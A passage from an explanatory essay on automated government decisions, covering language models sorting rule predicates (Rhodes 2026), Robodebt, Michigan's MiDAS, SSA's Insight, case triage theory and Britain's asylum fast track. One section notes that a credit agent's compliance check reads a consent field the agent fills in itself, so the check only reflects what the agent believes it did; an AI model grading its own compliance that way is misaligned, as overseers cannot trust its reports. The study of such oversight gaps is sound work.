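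### One claim for unemployment benefit

Suppose a woman leaves her job at a garden centre and claims unemployment benefit. Under an invented law, the agency pays her for a given week if she filed within 14 days, worked fewer than 20 hours that week and left her job for good cause. It can also fine her if she deliberately misstated something on the form.

| Predicate | What settles it | Who or what should decide it |
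|---|---|---|
| She filed within 14 days | Comparing two dates | A fixed check |
| She worked fewer than 20 hours | Comparing two numbers, if the first is known | A fixed check, but only with a reliable record of that week |
| She had good cause to leave | Weighing her reasons | A person, or a machine trusted with judgement |
| Her misstatement was deliberate | Inferring what she knew | A person, or a machine trusted with judgement |

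The hours are harder to check than the date. A computer can tell that 12 is less than 20, but it first needs a record showing that she worked 12 hours. If her employer told the state only what it paid her over a whole quarter, the computer can't calculate how long she worked in the second week of May. When a computer finds a mismatch between a claim and employers' wage records, the U.S. Department of Labor says states must try to verify the weekly earnings with the employer and give the claimant a chance to respond before they establish an overpayment.

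Deciding whether she had good cause to leave takes judgement even if everybody agrees on the facts. Say her manager cut her from 30 hours a week to 12 and she quit. If the form offers only "quit", "dismissed" and "laid off", she ticks "quit", the database stores a code, and a program can refuse everybody with that code. Whoever wrote that program has decided that a drastic cut in hours is never good cause, even though the program itself only looks up a code.

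Intent is harder still, because the records may not show it. Two claimants can enter the same wrong figure for their earnings, one because she gave her take-home pay when the form meant pay before tax, the other because she was hiding a second job. *Fraud/Fault Determinations under §69(a) and 25(j) of Chapter 151A*, Mass Legal Services' guidance for unemployment staff in Massachusetts, tells those who help a claimant with the forms to ask two questions that comparing databases cannot answer: why the overpayment arose, and how far she knew, or should have known, to give correct information.

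### How small sorting mistakes add up

Many decisions involve more than four predicates. Suppose one has ten, and whoever sorts them classifies each correctly 95 per cent of the time, with independent mistakes. The chance that all ten are right is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

so about four decisions in ten contain at least one misclassified predicate. To get all ten right 95 per cent of the time, the sorter would need to be right about 99.5 per cent of the time on each.

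Mistakes in real decisions are probably not independent. The share of decisions without a mistake would be 95 per cent if mistakes always fell on the same few confusing decisions, but only 50 per cent if no decision contained more than one.

Many of these mistakes do little harm. An official who receives a date comparison that a computer could have done wastes a minute on it. It is more harmful to give a predicate that needs judgement to a machine that can only run a fixed check. If three of the ten predicates need judgement, at least one of them will go to the machine in about 14 per cent of decisions. This mistake is also harder to notice than wasted time, which a manager can measure, because a decision that skipped a judgement looks like any other.

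An agency that designs a benefits system can sort the predicates once by whether they need judgement, with lawyers and months to argue about them. Any mistake recurs in every claim, but somebody might find it in the document that records the sorting. An AI agent that works under thousands of rules written by other people may have to sort predicates afresh before each action, too fast for anyone to review. The obvious solution is to have a language model sort them.

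### Four models and 832 predicates

*Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) tested whether language models can do this sorting. The models classified each predicate separately, as either checkable or a matter of judgement. A predicate was checkable if a fixed procedure could get the exact answer from stated facts, without interpretation. "Logs are retained for twenty-four months" is checkable, while "the disclosure is adequate" requires judgement. One sentence can contain both kinds. If a firm has to disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days, a program can count the days, but someone has to judge which conflicts are material.

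Of the 832 predicates, 200 were clear cases, 328 were written for the study, 231 came from the EU's AI Act and guidance by the American broker regulator FINRA, and 73 came from the operating rules of an AI agent that handles credit. Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 labelled all of them.

The models agreed almost perfectly on the clear cases, but on the regulatory text at least one model dissented on 61 per cent of the predicates. GPT-4o considered only 41 of the 231 predicates checkable, while Llama considered 145 checkable. Llama's 145 included all but two of GPT-4o's 41, so these two models may have had similar ideas about which predicates were most mechanical and differed mainly on how mechanical a predicate had to be to count as checkable.

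An agency can't simply pick the most cautious model, because GPT-4o was the most cautious on regulatory text but the least cautious on the agent's rules. It classed 62 of the 73 predicates in those rules as checkable, while Llama classed 48 that way. All four models leaned towards calling predicates in these rules checkable. Of the 24 predicates that needed judgement, GPT-4o wrongly classed 71 per cent as checkable, Sonnet 62 per cent, Llama 46 per cent and Opus 29 per cent.

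This makes agreement between models a poor safeguard, because a unanimous vote does little to catch a mistake that all four tend to make. On the regulatory text, all four classified 33 predicates as checkable and were wrong about one. On the agent's rules, they agreed on 41 and were wrong about seven.

Rhodes's explanation is that an agent's rules read like database operations. One rule forbids the agent to log a customer's consent unless the customer gave it explicitly. Somebody has to judge whether "I suppose that's fine" was explicit consent, but the rule looks like a lookup because the software records consent in a true-or-false field. The agent fills in that field itself, so reading it would only show whether the agent thought it had complied.

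### Attempts to improve the sorting

More detailed instructions made the models agree more often without making them reliable. Rhodes gave them a step-by-step procedure with eight worked examples, and the share of AI Act predicates on which they disagreed fell from 65 to 34 per cent. But across the regulatory text, the models' new agreements were right only 58 per cent of the time, whereas calling all of those predicates checkable would have been right 75 per cent of the time. Nearly all the mistakes were cautious, which reduced the risk but gave up much of the automation. With eight different but equally correct examples, the new agreements were right 76 per cent of the time. On the agent's rules, the longer instructions did not reduce disagreement at all.

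Rhodes then tried testing the check instead of asking about the predicate. A model writes a small program for the predicate, and the system accepts it only if it passes several tests. The program has to read fields that the agent can't alter, give a different answer when the relevant facts change, and give the same answer when only the wording of the record changes. This would reject the consent rule, because the agent writes the field that the rule relies on. On the agent's rules as a whole, the method accepted 20 predicates and was wrong about three. This 15 per cent error rate is barely better than the 17 per cent from unanimous agreement, which automated twice as many predicates. A program can also pass every test while checking only part of a rule. The program for one of the agent's rules covered only one of its three clauses.

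The measured error rates depend on what counts as a correct answer. For the regulatory text, another language model supplied the reference labels, so the error rates there partly measure disagreement between models. The four models' disagreement with each other doesn't depend on those labels. Rhodes also had one person sort 53 whole FINRA rules. The models disagreed with each other on 34 per cent of them, but they all leaned towards caution, whereas on the regulatory text they had leaned in opposite directions.

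The labels for the agent's rules came from the rule set itself, which marked 20 of the 24 "judgement" predicates as needing both a fixed check and a judge. Rhodes counted these 20 as judgement, which is reasonable because checking them only with code would skip the part that needs a judge. Counting them as checkable instead would leave four judgement predicates, too few to estimate an error rate reliably.

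It is also a single study by one author at a company, Confidential Core AI, and its rules come from one credit agent. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024. Rhodes later added a model trained to reason before answering, and it did worse than the other four, wrongly calling 92 per cent of the agent's judgement predicates checkable. But that model was small, so its result is weak evidence about the best current systems. Newer models are much better at applying norms, and they may well be better at sorting them too.

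Better sorting in Rhodes's sense would not solve the problem of the garden-centre worker's hours. His definition covers procedures that run on stated facts, and "fewer than 20 hours" can be checked only once somebody has stated the hours. Protecting a field from tampering doesn't solve this either. Welfare claimants could not alter Australia's official tax records, but those records gave income for a year, and the law depended on income in each fortnight.

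### Robodebt: a year divided by 26

The Australian government used Robodebt from 2015 to 2019 to find people it had overpaid in benefits. Recipients had to report their earnings each fortnight. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the system took a person's annual employment income from the tax office, spread it evenly over the fortnights of the year, and compared each average with what the person had reported. Where the average was higher, the system asked the person to show that they had not under-reported. If they did not, the government demanded repayment.

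In an invented example, a man earns A$2,600 a fortnight for ten fortnights, then loses his job and spends the other 16 on benefits, truthfully reporting that he earns nothing. Averaging his annual income of A$26,000 over 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so he appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 16 fortnights when he had no work. The tax record and the division are both correct. The system went wrong by treating the average as evidence of what he earned in a particular fortnight.

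The inference works only if a person's earnings were steady, which the system did not check and which was usually false. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed government data for the Royal Commission into the scheme, found that almost nobody with earnings had completely stable ones, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*. Many people also received benefits for only part of a year. In effect, the agency left the man to do the fact-finding and treated his silence as proof of the debt. He could have disproved it with old payslips, but the scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so he might have needed some from several years earlier.

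The government eventually admitted in court that it had no proper legal basis for debts calculated by averaging. It had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. These figures come from the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), which approved a class action settlement.

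In the declarations attached to the judgment, Justice Murphy (2021) treated a debt as invalid where the government had relied solely on averaged tax data, without evidence that the person was likely to have earned at a constant rate or other support for that assumption. This left room for using averages, which might be good evidence against somebody on a fixed salary. The judge thought the claims were weak for class action members whose debts officials had worked out from payslips and bank statements. Comparing the two sets of records was a sensible way to decide whom to ask about their income, but it could not establish what they owed.

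The failure was more than a sorting mistake. The Department of Social Services had advised that using averages in this way was unlawful, but the Royal Commission found that the proposal put to a cabinet committee in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. In April 2017 the Ombudsman decided that the scheme complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later concluded that one official had intentionally misled the department while the proposal was being prepared, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It called both serious corrupt conduct, but found too little admissible evidence to establish criminal offences.

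An internal list of predicates is therefore not enough, because officials who want a scheme to go ahead can leave out the awkward ones. Publishing the list would make that harder. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies make the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available for independent experts to examine. An expert who read that the system divided annual income by 26 could have asked, without seeing any code, what happened to people with irregular work.

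### MiDAS: from a mismatch to fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency also averaged people's earnings, and its software then inferred fraud on even weaker grounds. From October 2013 to August 2015, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) compared claims with other records and decided many fraud cases without human review. According to Midpage's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a summary of a federal appeal over the system, MiDAS sent people a multiple-choice questionnaire that did not explain why it had flagged them. If they failed to reply, or selected any affirmative answer, it automatically found them guilty of fraud. The agency stopped their benefits, imposed a fourfold penalty, and took money from their wages and tax refunds.

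To find an overpayment, the agency has to establish what a claimant earned and what she should have received. To find fraud, it also has to establish that she meant to deceive. A mismatch between two records is some evidence of an overpayment but very little evidence of intent. An unanswered questionnaire doesn't add much, because the claimant may have moved or stopped checking the account. Teddy Broe, one of the people who sued, did not at first contest a decision that left him owing more than $8,000. He later explained that the agency had sent its messages to an online account he no longer used because his benefits had ended.

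The agency made both findings against Grant Bauserman in December 2014. It sent him one notice saying he had been ineligible for benefits and another saying he had intentionally misled it, and it demanded $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency still took his tax refund the following June. In September 2015, after looking at the information he had supplied, it declared both decisions "null and void" and later returned his money. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) recounts both men's cases and allowed claims for damages to go ahead. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that the lawsuit ended in January 2024 with a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people.

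By then the state had reviewed every unappealed fraud finding from the period. The results appear in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| How the agency originally decided | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

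That comes to roughly 44,000 reversals. Some sources give a higher error rate of 93 per cent, but the Associated Press (2017) reported that figure when the state had reviewed only 22,427 cases.

The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. So MiDAS may often have correctly flagged a problem with the payment. It could have scored respectably on a test that measured only how well it detected overpayments, while wrongly accusing thousands of people of fraud. Each predicate therefore needs its own test, against evidence relevant to it.

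Adding an official doesn't necessarily solve the problem, since the second row of the table shows that investigators still left thousands of unsound findings in place. They probably helped, but the gap between 85 and 44 per cent doesn't measure how much, because the agency may have sent them different kinds of cases. One reason for the errors appears in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), which covers the first 14,454 of these cases that reviewers re-examined. The agency reversed 6,872 of them, and in 72 per cent of the reversals it had originally averaged the claimant's wages over a whole quarter.

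Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter and then loses her job. Averaging her earnings over the quarter assigns $500 to every week, including the eight in which she had no work. An investigator who sees $500 beside a week for which she reported nothing has good reason to suspect her, unless the investigator has been told that the figure is an average. Having a person judge her intent does little good if that person mistakes the average for a record of what she earned that week. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this use of averaging.

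### Checking parts of a decision that a person makes

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) has used software to support far more discretionary decisions, while leaving the decisions themselves to people. It pays disability benefits to people who cannot work because of a medical condition that will probably last at least a year or end in death. Adjudicators work through five questions: whether the claimant is already doing substantial work, whether she has a severe impairment, whether it is as serious as one of about 200 listed conditions, whether she can still do a past job, and whether she can do any other job that exists in significant numbers. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes how the agency built tools around this sequence.

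The last question shows how a mechanical step can rest openly on a judgement. The agency's tables, known as the Grid Rules, combine a claimant's age, education, work experience and remaining capacity for work, and direct a finding of "disabled" or "not disabled". Reading the tables takes no judgement, but deciding how much capacity a person with chronic back pain has left takes a great deal. A computer could do the lookup perfectly and still give the wrong answer if the adjudicator had misjudged the pain. Unlike in Robodebt, the adjudicator has to make a finding about capacity, which the claimant can see and dispute.

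The agency's appeals body mapped the possible paths through the five questions and found about 2,000 types of decision. It turned this map into an electronic form that led staff through the analysis. Before that, they had mostly written free-form notes, which varied a lot. Officials then used the form's data to find which policies caused the most mistakes, and made hundreds of changes to the guidance for adjudicators. Nearly all the mistakes were inadvertent. Adjudicators had developed shortcuts that usually led to the right result but occasionally skipped something that mattered.

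A checking tool is well suited to catching that kind of mistake. The SSA's tool, Insight, reads a draft decision, extracts its findings, compares them with the agency's records and looks for about 30 possible problems. For instance, if a draft relies on a regulation for claimants of a certain age, Insight can look up the claimant's date of birth and flag the draft if the regulation doesn't apply to her. It doesn't decide any part of the case or recommend a particular correction. Appeals staff have had it since late 2017 and hearings staff since late 2018.

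Insight's own mistakes therefore do fairly little harm. After a false alarm, a staff member spends a few minutes finding that nothing is wrong. When Insight misses a problem, the draft is no worse than it would have been without it, unless people have grown careless because they expect the software to catch everything. After false alarms from MiDAS, by contrast, people received demands for money, such as the one Grant Bauserman got for $19,910.

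This arrangement saves much less work than delegation, because a person still has to decide every case. That matters because most claimants who appealed between 2008 and 2019 waited more than a year, and nearly 110,000 people died before they got a final decision. The SSA's internal studies associated Insight with better work and faster processing, but Glaze and colleagues note that formal evaluations of its effect on accuracy have been limited. Insight may also miss some of the agency's most consequential mistakes. If a judge wrongly disbelieves a claimant about her pain, Insight may not flag the decision as long as it has the right date of birth, cites the right regulation and answers all five questions in order.

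## Sorting cases into simple and complex, and how the sorting fails

A tool such as the Social Security Administration's Insight saves limited work because it leaves every decision with a person. To save more, an agency has to let a machine decide some cases alone, and it has to pick those cases before anyone has examined them properly. This is a form of triage, similar to a hospital nurse deciding who sees a doctor first. But a patient whose illness the nurse underestimates will usually still see a doctor, while a claimant whose complex case goes to a machine may never reach a person.

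### When a person is worth paying for

An official's attention is worth buying when it prevents more harm than it costs. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), a paper about software that can consult an expert for a fee, states the condition for a single case: consulting pays when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the fee. An agency can turn this round and send a case to the machine when

(machine's chance of error − official's chance of error) × harm from an error < cost of the official's time

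Suppose an official's time costs $40 a case and a wrong decision does $1,000 of harm. The machine should decide the case if its chance of error is less than 4 percentage points higher than the official's. If a mistake does $20,000 of harm, as it might when a tenant loses her home, the margin shrinks to 0.2 points. Of two equally doubtful cases, one may therefore belong with the machine and the other with the official.

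Triage is attractive because an agency can apply this condition to each case separately. A machine that makes more mistakes than officials overall may still match them on most cases. The form of the norm affects the result only by changing one of the quantities in the formula. Complexity matters because it usually raises the machine's chance of error more than the official's. If both would be guessing, paying for an official doesn't improve accuracy. It might still give the claimant a hearing, and an agency that values hearings for their own sake should subtract that value from the cost of the official's time.

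Engineers have studied a simpler version of the problem for decades. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for deciding when a pattern-recognition system should decline to classify something. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for declining, the system should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) applies this rule to yes-or-no questions. With c at 0.2, the system answers yes when the probability of yes is above 80 per cent, answers no when it is below 20 per cent, and declines in between. It doesn't need the exact probability, because 88 and 96 per cent lead to the same answer.

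Chow's rule assigns the same cost to passing on a case, regardless of how accurately the person who receives it decides. In the $1,000 example, c is 40 ÷ 1,000, or 0.04, so a machine backed by infallible officials should decide only when its estimated probability of being right is at least 96 per cent. If the officials would decide 5 per cent of such cases wrongly, the threshold falls to 91 per cent. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. An agency could use them to require a higher probability for a refusal than for a grant.

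### What people do with the machine's estimate

Officials may decide differently once they see the machine's confidence level, so an agency can't put a fixed number for their accuracy into the formula. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, account for this by measuring V(x), the share of cases people get right when they are shown the machine's estimate x of the probability of "yes". A machine deciding alone would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. If accuracy is the only aim, the designer should automate the cases where that probability is higher than V(x) and, in settings like theirs, give people the rest along with the machine's estimate.

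The economists tried this on fact-checking. They paid 1,501 people in the United States to judge 30 statements each as true or false. Participants earned a bonus for every correct answer and could search the web. GPT-4o estimated the chance that each statement was true. When its estimate was 50 per cent, people were right 62 per cent of the time, so their judgements were useful. When its estimate was below 33 per cent or above 69 per cent, people did worse than they would have done by copying it. Their main mistake was to trust their own information too much. Of the statements they reported as definitely false, 29 per cent were true.

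A second experiment, with new participants, compared ways of dividing the work.

| Who decided | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the machine's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the estimate | 72.3% |
| The machine alone | 73.3% |
| The machine when confident, otherwise people without the estimate | 74.7% |
| The machine when confident, otherwise people with the estimate | 74.9% |

Dividing the statements between people and the machine was more accurate than giving them all to one or the other. People also spent 55 per cent less time than when they were shown the machine's estimate for every statement. When the machine handled the statements for which its confidence was high, showing people its estimates for the rest made no clear difference.

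Those cut-offs should worry anyone who hopes to delegate only simple cases, because the machine took some statements on which it had nearly a one-in-three chance of being wrong. That was the right choice, since people would have been wrong more often, but a claimant refused at 70 per cent confidence would probably not consider her case simple. The method gives each case to whoever is likely to decide it better, so a case can go to the machine either because it is easy or because people are bad at it. Trained officials with a full file might beat the machine over a wider range than members of the public who spent about 47 seconds on each statement, so an agency would have to measure V(x) for its own staff and cases.

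Assigning each case to either the machine or the official can also waste information that only the other has. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) shows this with a mathematical example, adapted here to benefits. Suppose there are four possible payments. The machine has the claimant's income band, which narrows the choice to two. The official knows whether a child lives with her, which also leaves two. Each has to guess and is right half the time, so no way of dividing the cases gets more than half of them right. If the official enters the answer about the child, the machine gets every payment right.

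This matters more when the people and the machine have different information. In the fact-checking experiment, a formula that combined people's answers with the machine's estimates would have been right 75.3 per cent of the time, hardly better than dividing the statements between them. Officials who have spoken to a claimant probably have more information that the machine lacks than the people in the experiment did. In that case, asking an official for one fact can be a better use of their time than asking for a whole decision.

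### A likely ruling and a true fact

The probabilities discussed so far have been chances that an answer is correct. Legal software often predicts something different, which is how a court would rule. Casey and Niblett, in *Problems with Probability*, explain the difference with an invented cyclist, Pattie, who is hurt when she swerves to avoid a speeding car. She sues a delivery company for $1 million.

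In one version, software reads a blurred number plate and finds an 80 per cent chance that the car belonged to the company's driver. Whose car it was is a question of fact, and civil courts already treat a fact as proved when it is more likely than not. Casey and Niblett see no new difficulty there. In the other version, everybody agrees who was driving, and the company is liable only if the driver was its employee rather than an independent contractor. Canadian courts decide that by weighing the whole relationship. The software compares the case with past judgments and predicts an 80 per cent chance that a court would call the driver an employee. This figure means that judges would find the driver an employee in 80 of 100 such cases and a contractor in the other 20, because there is no hidden fact to be uncertain about.

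A court that turned every prediction above 50 per cent into a win for the claimant would change the law. If claimants now win 80 of every 100 similar cases, for example, the companies that win the other 20 would lose them. The change would be greatest for claims with chances near 50 per cent. Claims for $1 million with chances of 49 and 51 per cent now each settle for about $500,000. With a cut-off at 50 per cent, the first would be worth nothing and the second the full $1 million, and the parties would start disputing whose software the court should use.

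Casey and Niblett consider three other approaches. A court could award $800,000 on a $1 million claim with an 80 per cent chance of success, but then a defendant with a 2 per cent chance of losing would always have to pay something. It could draw lots so that 80 such claimants in 100 win, which many people would find intolerable. Or it could use triage, letting the software decide only when the predicted chance of liability is below 5 per cent or above 95 per cent, and leaving everything else to judges. Triage would leave most outcomes unchanged, but a court under pressure to save money could keep widening the bands until it was close to a 50 per cent cut-off again.

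Even the narrow bands would change some results. If a court gives the machine 1,000 claims that each have a 3 per cent chance of success, about 30 people who would have won before a judge will lose. Some of them would have won only by drawing an unusually generous judge, and there is little reason to regret their losses. Others would have won because of something the software had no way to record, such as a witness who lost credibility under questioning. The prediction can't be used to separate the two groups, though only the second had complex cases that the triage missed.

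### Ten thousand cases

In an invented example, an agency receives 10,000 cases, of which 5 per cent are complex. A fairly good triage system classifies 90 per cent of each kind correctly. The machine then gets 1 per cent of simple cases and 40 per cent of complex ones wrong.

| | Sent to officials | Sent to the machine | Machine's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple cases | 950 | 8,550 | about 86 |
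| Complex cases | 450 | 50 | 20 |
| Total | 1,400 | 8,600 | about 106 |

The machine's overall error rate of 1.2 per cent would look good in an annual report. But 20 of its roughly 106 errors fall on the 50 people with complex cases, who make up only 0.6 per cent of its caseload. An ordinary sample could easily miss such a small group, which is a problem for the audits discussed in a later section.

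Of the 1,400 cases officials receive, 950, or about two-thirds, are simple and need no judgement. Officials may start to hurry, or their managers may ask for a filter that sends them fewer cases. Either response would hurt people whose cases are complex.

The agency could make the triage more cautious. Suppose it now correctly identifies 98 per cent of complex cases but only 70 per cent of simple ones. It misses 10 complex cases instead of 50, and officials have to decide 3,340 cases instead of 1,400. At $40 each, the extra cases cost $77,600. If officials get 15 per cent of complex cases wrong and do no better than the machine on simple ones, sending them 40 more complex cases prevents 10 errors, at a cost of $7,760 per error. That is worth spending to prevent a wrongful eviction but not a mistaken parking fine.

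The share of complex cases matters as much as the quality of the sorting. Cai and Zychlinski, in *When AI Is Not Enough*, study hospitals where software sorts scans into suspected-positive and suspected-negative queues. Their formula carries over directly:

missed share = (complex cases missed) ÷ (complex cases missed + simple cases sent to the machine)

If 5 per cent of 10,000 cases are complex, 50 of the 8,600 cases sent to the machine are complex, or 0.6 per cent. If half were complex, the same triage system would send the machine 500 complex cases and 4,500 simple ones, so 10 per cent of its caseload would be complex. A supplier could truthfully advertise 90 per cent accuracy to both a parking authority and an asylum office, but the asylum office would get a far worse result because more of its cases are complex. The share of complex cases can also change after the system starts work,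 as the next section explains.

In the hospitals that Cai and Zychlinski model, radiologists review both queues, so a patient whose illness the AI misses waits longer but still gets a human reading unless she leaves first. Delegation removes that human reading. AI triage has drawbacks even when radiologists review both queues. They can take longer to correct a wrong label than to confirm a right one, and in extreme cases a department does better without AI triage.

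Cai and Zychlinski also mention a 1961 proposal by Van der Zee and Theil to put customers whom a classifier is likely to misclassify in a separate queue. An agency could have an official look at each doubtful case for five minutes, which would take much less time than a full human decision and might catch many of the complex cases.

### Why complex cases look simple

In practice, missed cases have causes, and several of these repeatedly disadvantage the same people. The example leaves this out because it treats missed cases as random.

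Sorting probably fails most often because the decisive fact isn't available on the first day. A triage system works from whatever the form or database contains. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that can decline to answer, explains that more training data does not help when the inputs lack something the answer depends on. If 500 claimants submit identical forms and 20 of them have complex cases, no model can identify those 20 from the forms. It can learn that about 4 per cent of such cases are complex, and decline to answer for the whole group if the stakes are high enough, but only if somebody recorded which earlier cases turned out to be complex.

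Sometimes nobody can tell that a case is complex until an official has worked through the file. This makes sorting by difficulty different from sorting by subject, which software already does well. Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024), in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, note that a tool that sorts requests for legal advice by area of law is fairly easy to test, because the request contains the relevant information and lawyers can label the right answer. A tenant's first letter is enough to show that her case is about rent, but not that her neighbour will contradict the landlord's ledger. A supplier's good results at sorting by subject are therefore weak evidence that its product can sort by difficulty.

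Agencies and courts may use the value of a claim instead, because they know it from the start. But value has little to do with difficulty. A landlord who keeps a £300 deposit because of a stain may start an argument about photographs, damp and who painted the wall. A bank that claims £200,000 on a loan may face a borrower who admits the debt. A value limit would send the deposit dispute to the machine and the loan claim to a judge. Small claims aren't always quick. Casey and Niblett report that disputes over less than C$25,000 take more than nine months on average in Ontario, though much of that may be waiting time. A value limit makes more sense as a cap on the harm a machine can do, though losing £300 matters more to a tenant on benefits than to her landlord.

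Some people with complex cases can't explain them. A claimant with a learning difficulty may leave the "exceptional circumstances" box empty, just as someone with nothing to add would, while a claimant with a lawyer may send four paragraphs. The free-text field on German tax returns has this weakness, though it works well for taxpayers who know their situation is unusual and can describe it.

Past outcomes can also mislead a triage system. A developer who needs thousands of examples of simple cases might use decisions that nobody contested, but uncontested decisions can be wrong. In a later review, Michigan reversed most of the unappealed fraud findings that its computer had made alone. A model trained on those findings before the review would have learned to treat them as correct, easy decisions. It would also have learned to recognise the sort of people who don't appeal, and to send their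 cases to the machine.

The last cause is confident error on unfamiliar cases. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguity from novelty as reasons for a model to decline to answer. A case is ambiguous when the model can't reliably tell the possible answers apart, for instance because similar cases have been decided differently. A confidence score can often detect this. A novel case is unlike anything in the training data, and the model may be confident but wrong about it. Suppose an agency trained its model when nearly every claimant had one employer, and a driver who works through three apps now applies. His earnings resemble those from a student's summer job, so the model gives the wrong answer with 99 per cent confidence.

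A separate filter that measures how far each case is from the training data could flag the driver's case. But it doesn't measure where the model tends to go wrong, so it is little use for ambiguous cases, and an agency probably needs both kinds of check. The distance from the training data is hard to measure for a commercial language model because the agency doesn't know what the developer trained it on.

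Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine decision might not protect the driver, because a well-calibrated model's errors can all fall on one group. A model that is 98 per cent sure of each of 1,000 decisions and wrong about 20 is well calibrated, even if all 20 errors are among the 25 claimants who work through apps. Those claimants would have grounds for complaint only if they could make the agency measure calibration for app workers separately.

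### Asylum claims thought suitable for a quick decision

Britain tried sorting asylum claims by how quickly it could decide them, with people doing both the sorting and the deciding. From 2000, the Home Office detained some asylum seekers so that it could deal with their claims quickly, in a scheme later called the Detained Fast Track. The High Court judge Ouseley (2014) examined the scheme in detail in *Detention Action v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, a challenge brought by a charity for immigration detainees. The basic test for entry had always been whether a claim was suitable for a quick decision. In 2012 the scheme took 2,482 people, about 9 per cent of applicants, and aimed to decide each claim within 10 to 14 days.

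Officials chose the cases mainly from a screening interview about identity, travel, health and, briefly, what the applicant feared. They did not ask whether the applicant had been tortured, because the Home Office thought that people might not be ready to talk about it and that denying it early could count against them later. Its policy generally excluded anyone with independent evidence of torture, but the people this exclusion was meant for rarely had such evidence at that stage.

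Victims of trafficking had a similar difficulty. The policy excluded them once a specialist body had found reasonable grounds to believe they were victims, but the body was very unlikely to make that finding before the screening interview. Some victims were too frightened of reprisals to identify themselves.

The sorting also took account of factors unrelated to difficulty. Officials used a list that marked countries red, amber or green, mainly by how easily Britain could get the travel papers to send someone back. Ouseley thought it would be absurd to ignore such practicalities. That seems fair for a scheme whose purposes included quick removal, but a claim could then look suitable partly because a refusal would be easy to carry out.

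The Home Office relied on later safeguards to catch what screening missed. Doctors in detention centres had to report anyone they were concerned might be a victim of torture. Between April and September 2013, only four people, apparently out of all immigration detainees, left detention because of these reports. Far more left because one of two specialist charities had given them an appointment. Ouseley concluded that the doctors' reports were not the effective safeguard they were supposed to be. Missed torture cases were therefore escalated mainly through charities that the Home Office did not run, and the rising number of referrals was straining at least one of them.

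The judge still found most of the scheme lawful. ECRE (2014), a European refugee organisation, listed the parts he upheld, including the basic test of whether a claim suited "a quick but fair decision" and the choice not to exclude whole groups of vulnerable people. According to the case summary *Detention Action v Secretary of State for The Home Department*, he found an unacceptable risk of unfairness only because, in too many cases, a conscientious lawyer did not have time to do the work properly. A system that sorts cases on little information can be fair if someone has a real chance to find its mistakes, and here that person was supposed to be the lawyer.

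The appeals were faster still. A second High Court judge, Nicol (2015), compared the two sets of rules. An ordinary appellant had 14 days to appeal, while someone on the fast track had two working days and would normally have a hearing within seven working days of the refusal. The tribunal could move a case to the ordinary track if it could not decide the case justly in the time allowed. But in practice appellants could argue for a transfer in person only on the day of the hearing, so their lawyers had to prepare the whole appeal as well as the argument that they needed more time.

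Nicol ruled the appeal rules unlawful in June 2015. Gherson's *Administrative Court Finds Asylum Fast-Track Procedure Unlawful* quotes him as calling them "structurally unfair" because the short timetable and limited powers came "together with the imposition of this disadvantage on the appellant by the respondent". The respondent was the Home Office, which had chosen which of its opponents would get two days. An agency would be in much the same position if its software decided which claimants got a quick machine decision and the agency then defended those decisions on appeal.

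The Court of Appeal upheld the ruling in July, finding the rules "systemically unfair and unjust", according to EIN (2015), an immigration law information service. Detention Action's *further defeat for government over fast track asylum process* (2015) reported that 323 people had left the fast track between 26 June, when the appeals process stopped, and late July.

The scheme's statistics could not show whether the sorting worked. Any claim put on the fast track got a fast decision, and so appeared to have been suitable for one. The Home Office refused 99 per cent of fast-track claims, against 74 per cent of others, and 93 per cent of the fast-track refusals survived an appeal. Officials may have been good at spotting weak claims, but they were supposed to select claims that could be decided quickly. If they had picked out clear cases of both kinds, strong and weak, they should have granted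 more than 1 per cent. The speed may also have caused some refusals, because people had less time to find evidence. The appeal figures can't settle the matter, since the appeals ran on a compressed timetable as well.

Ouseley suggested that interviewers tell applicants the timetable and ask if there was any reason why their claims did not suit it, a simple improvement that would work just as well for software. He doubted that this would always bring out the most sensitive facts, but it would at least tell people what the interviewer was trying to decide. He also thought that when new evidence emerged, the Home Office should have to show that a claim still belonged on the fast track, instead of leaving applicants to prove that it had made a mistake.

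### How often people sort cases wrongly

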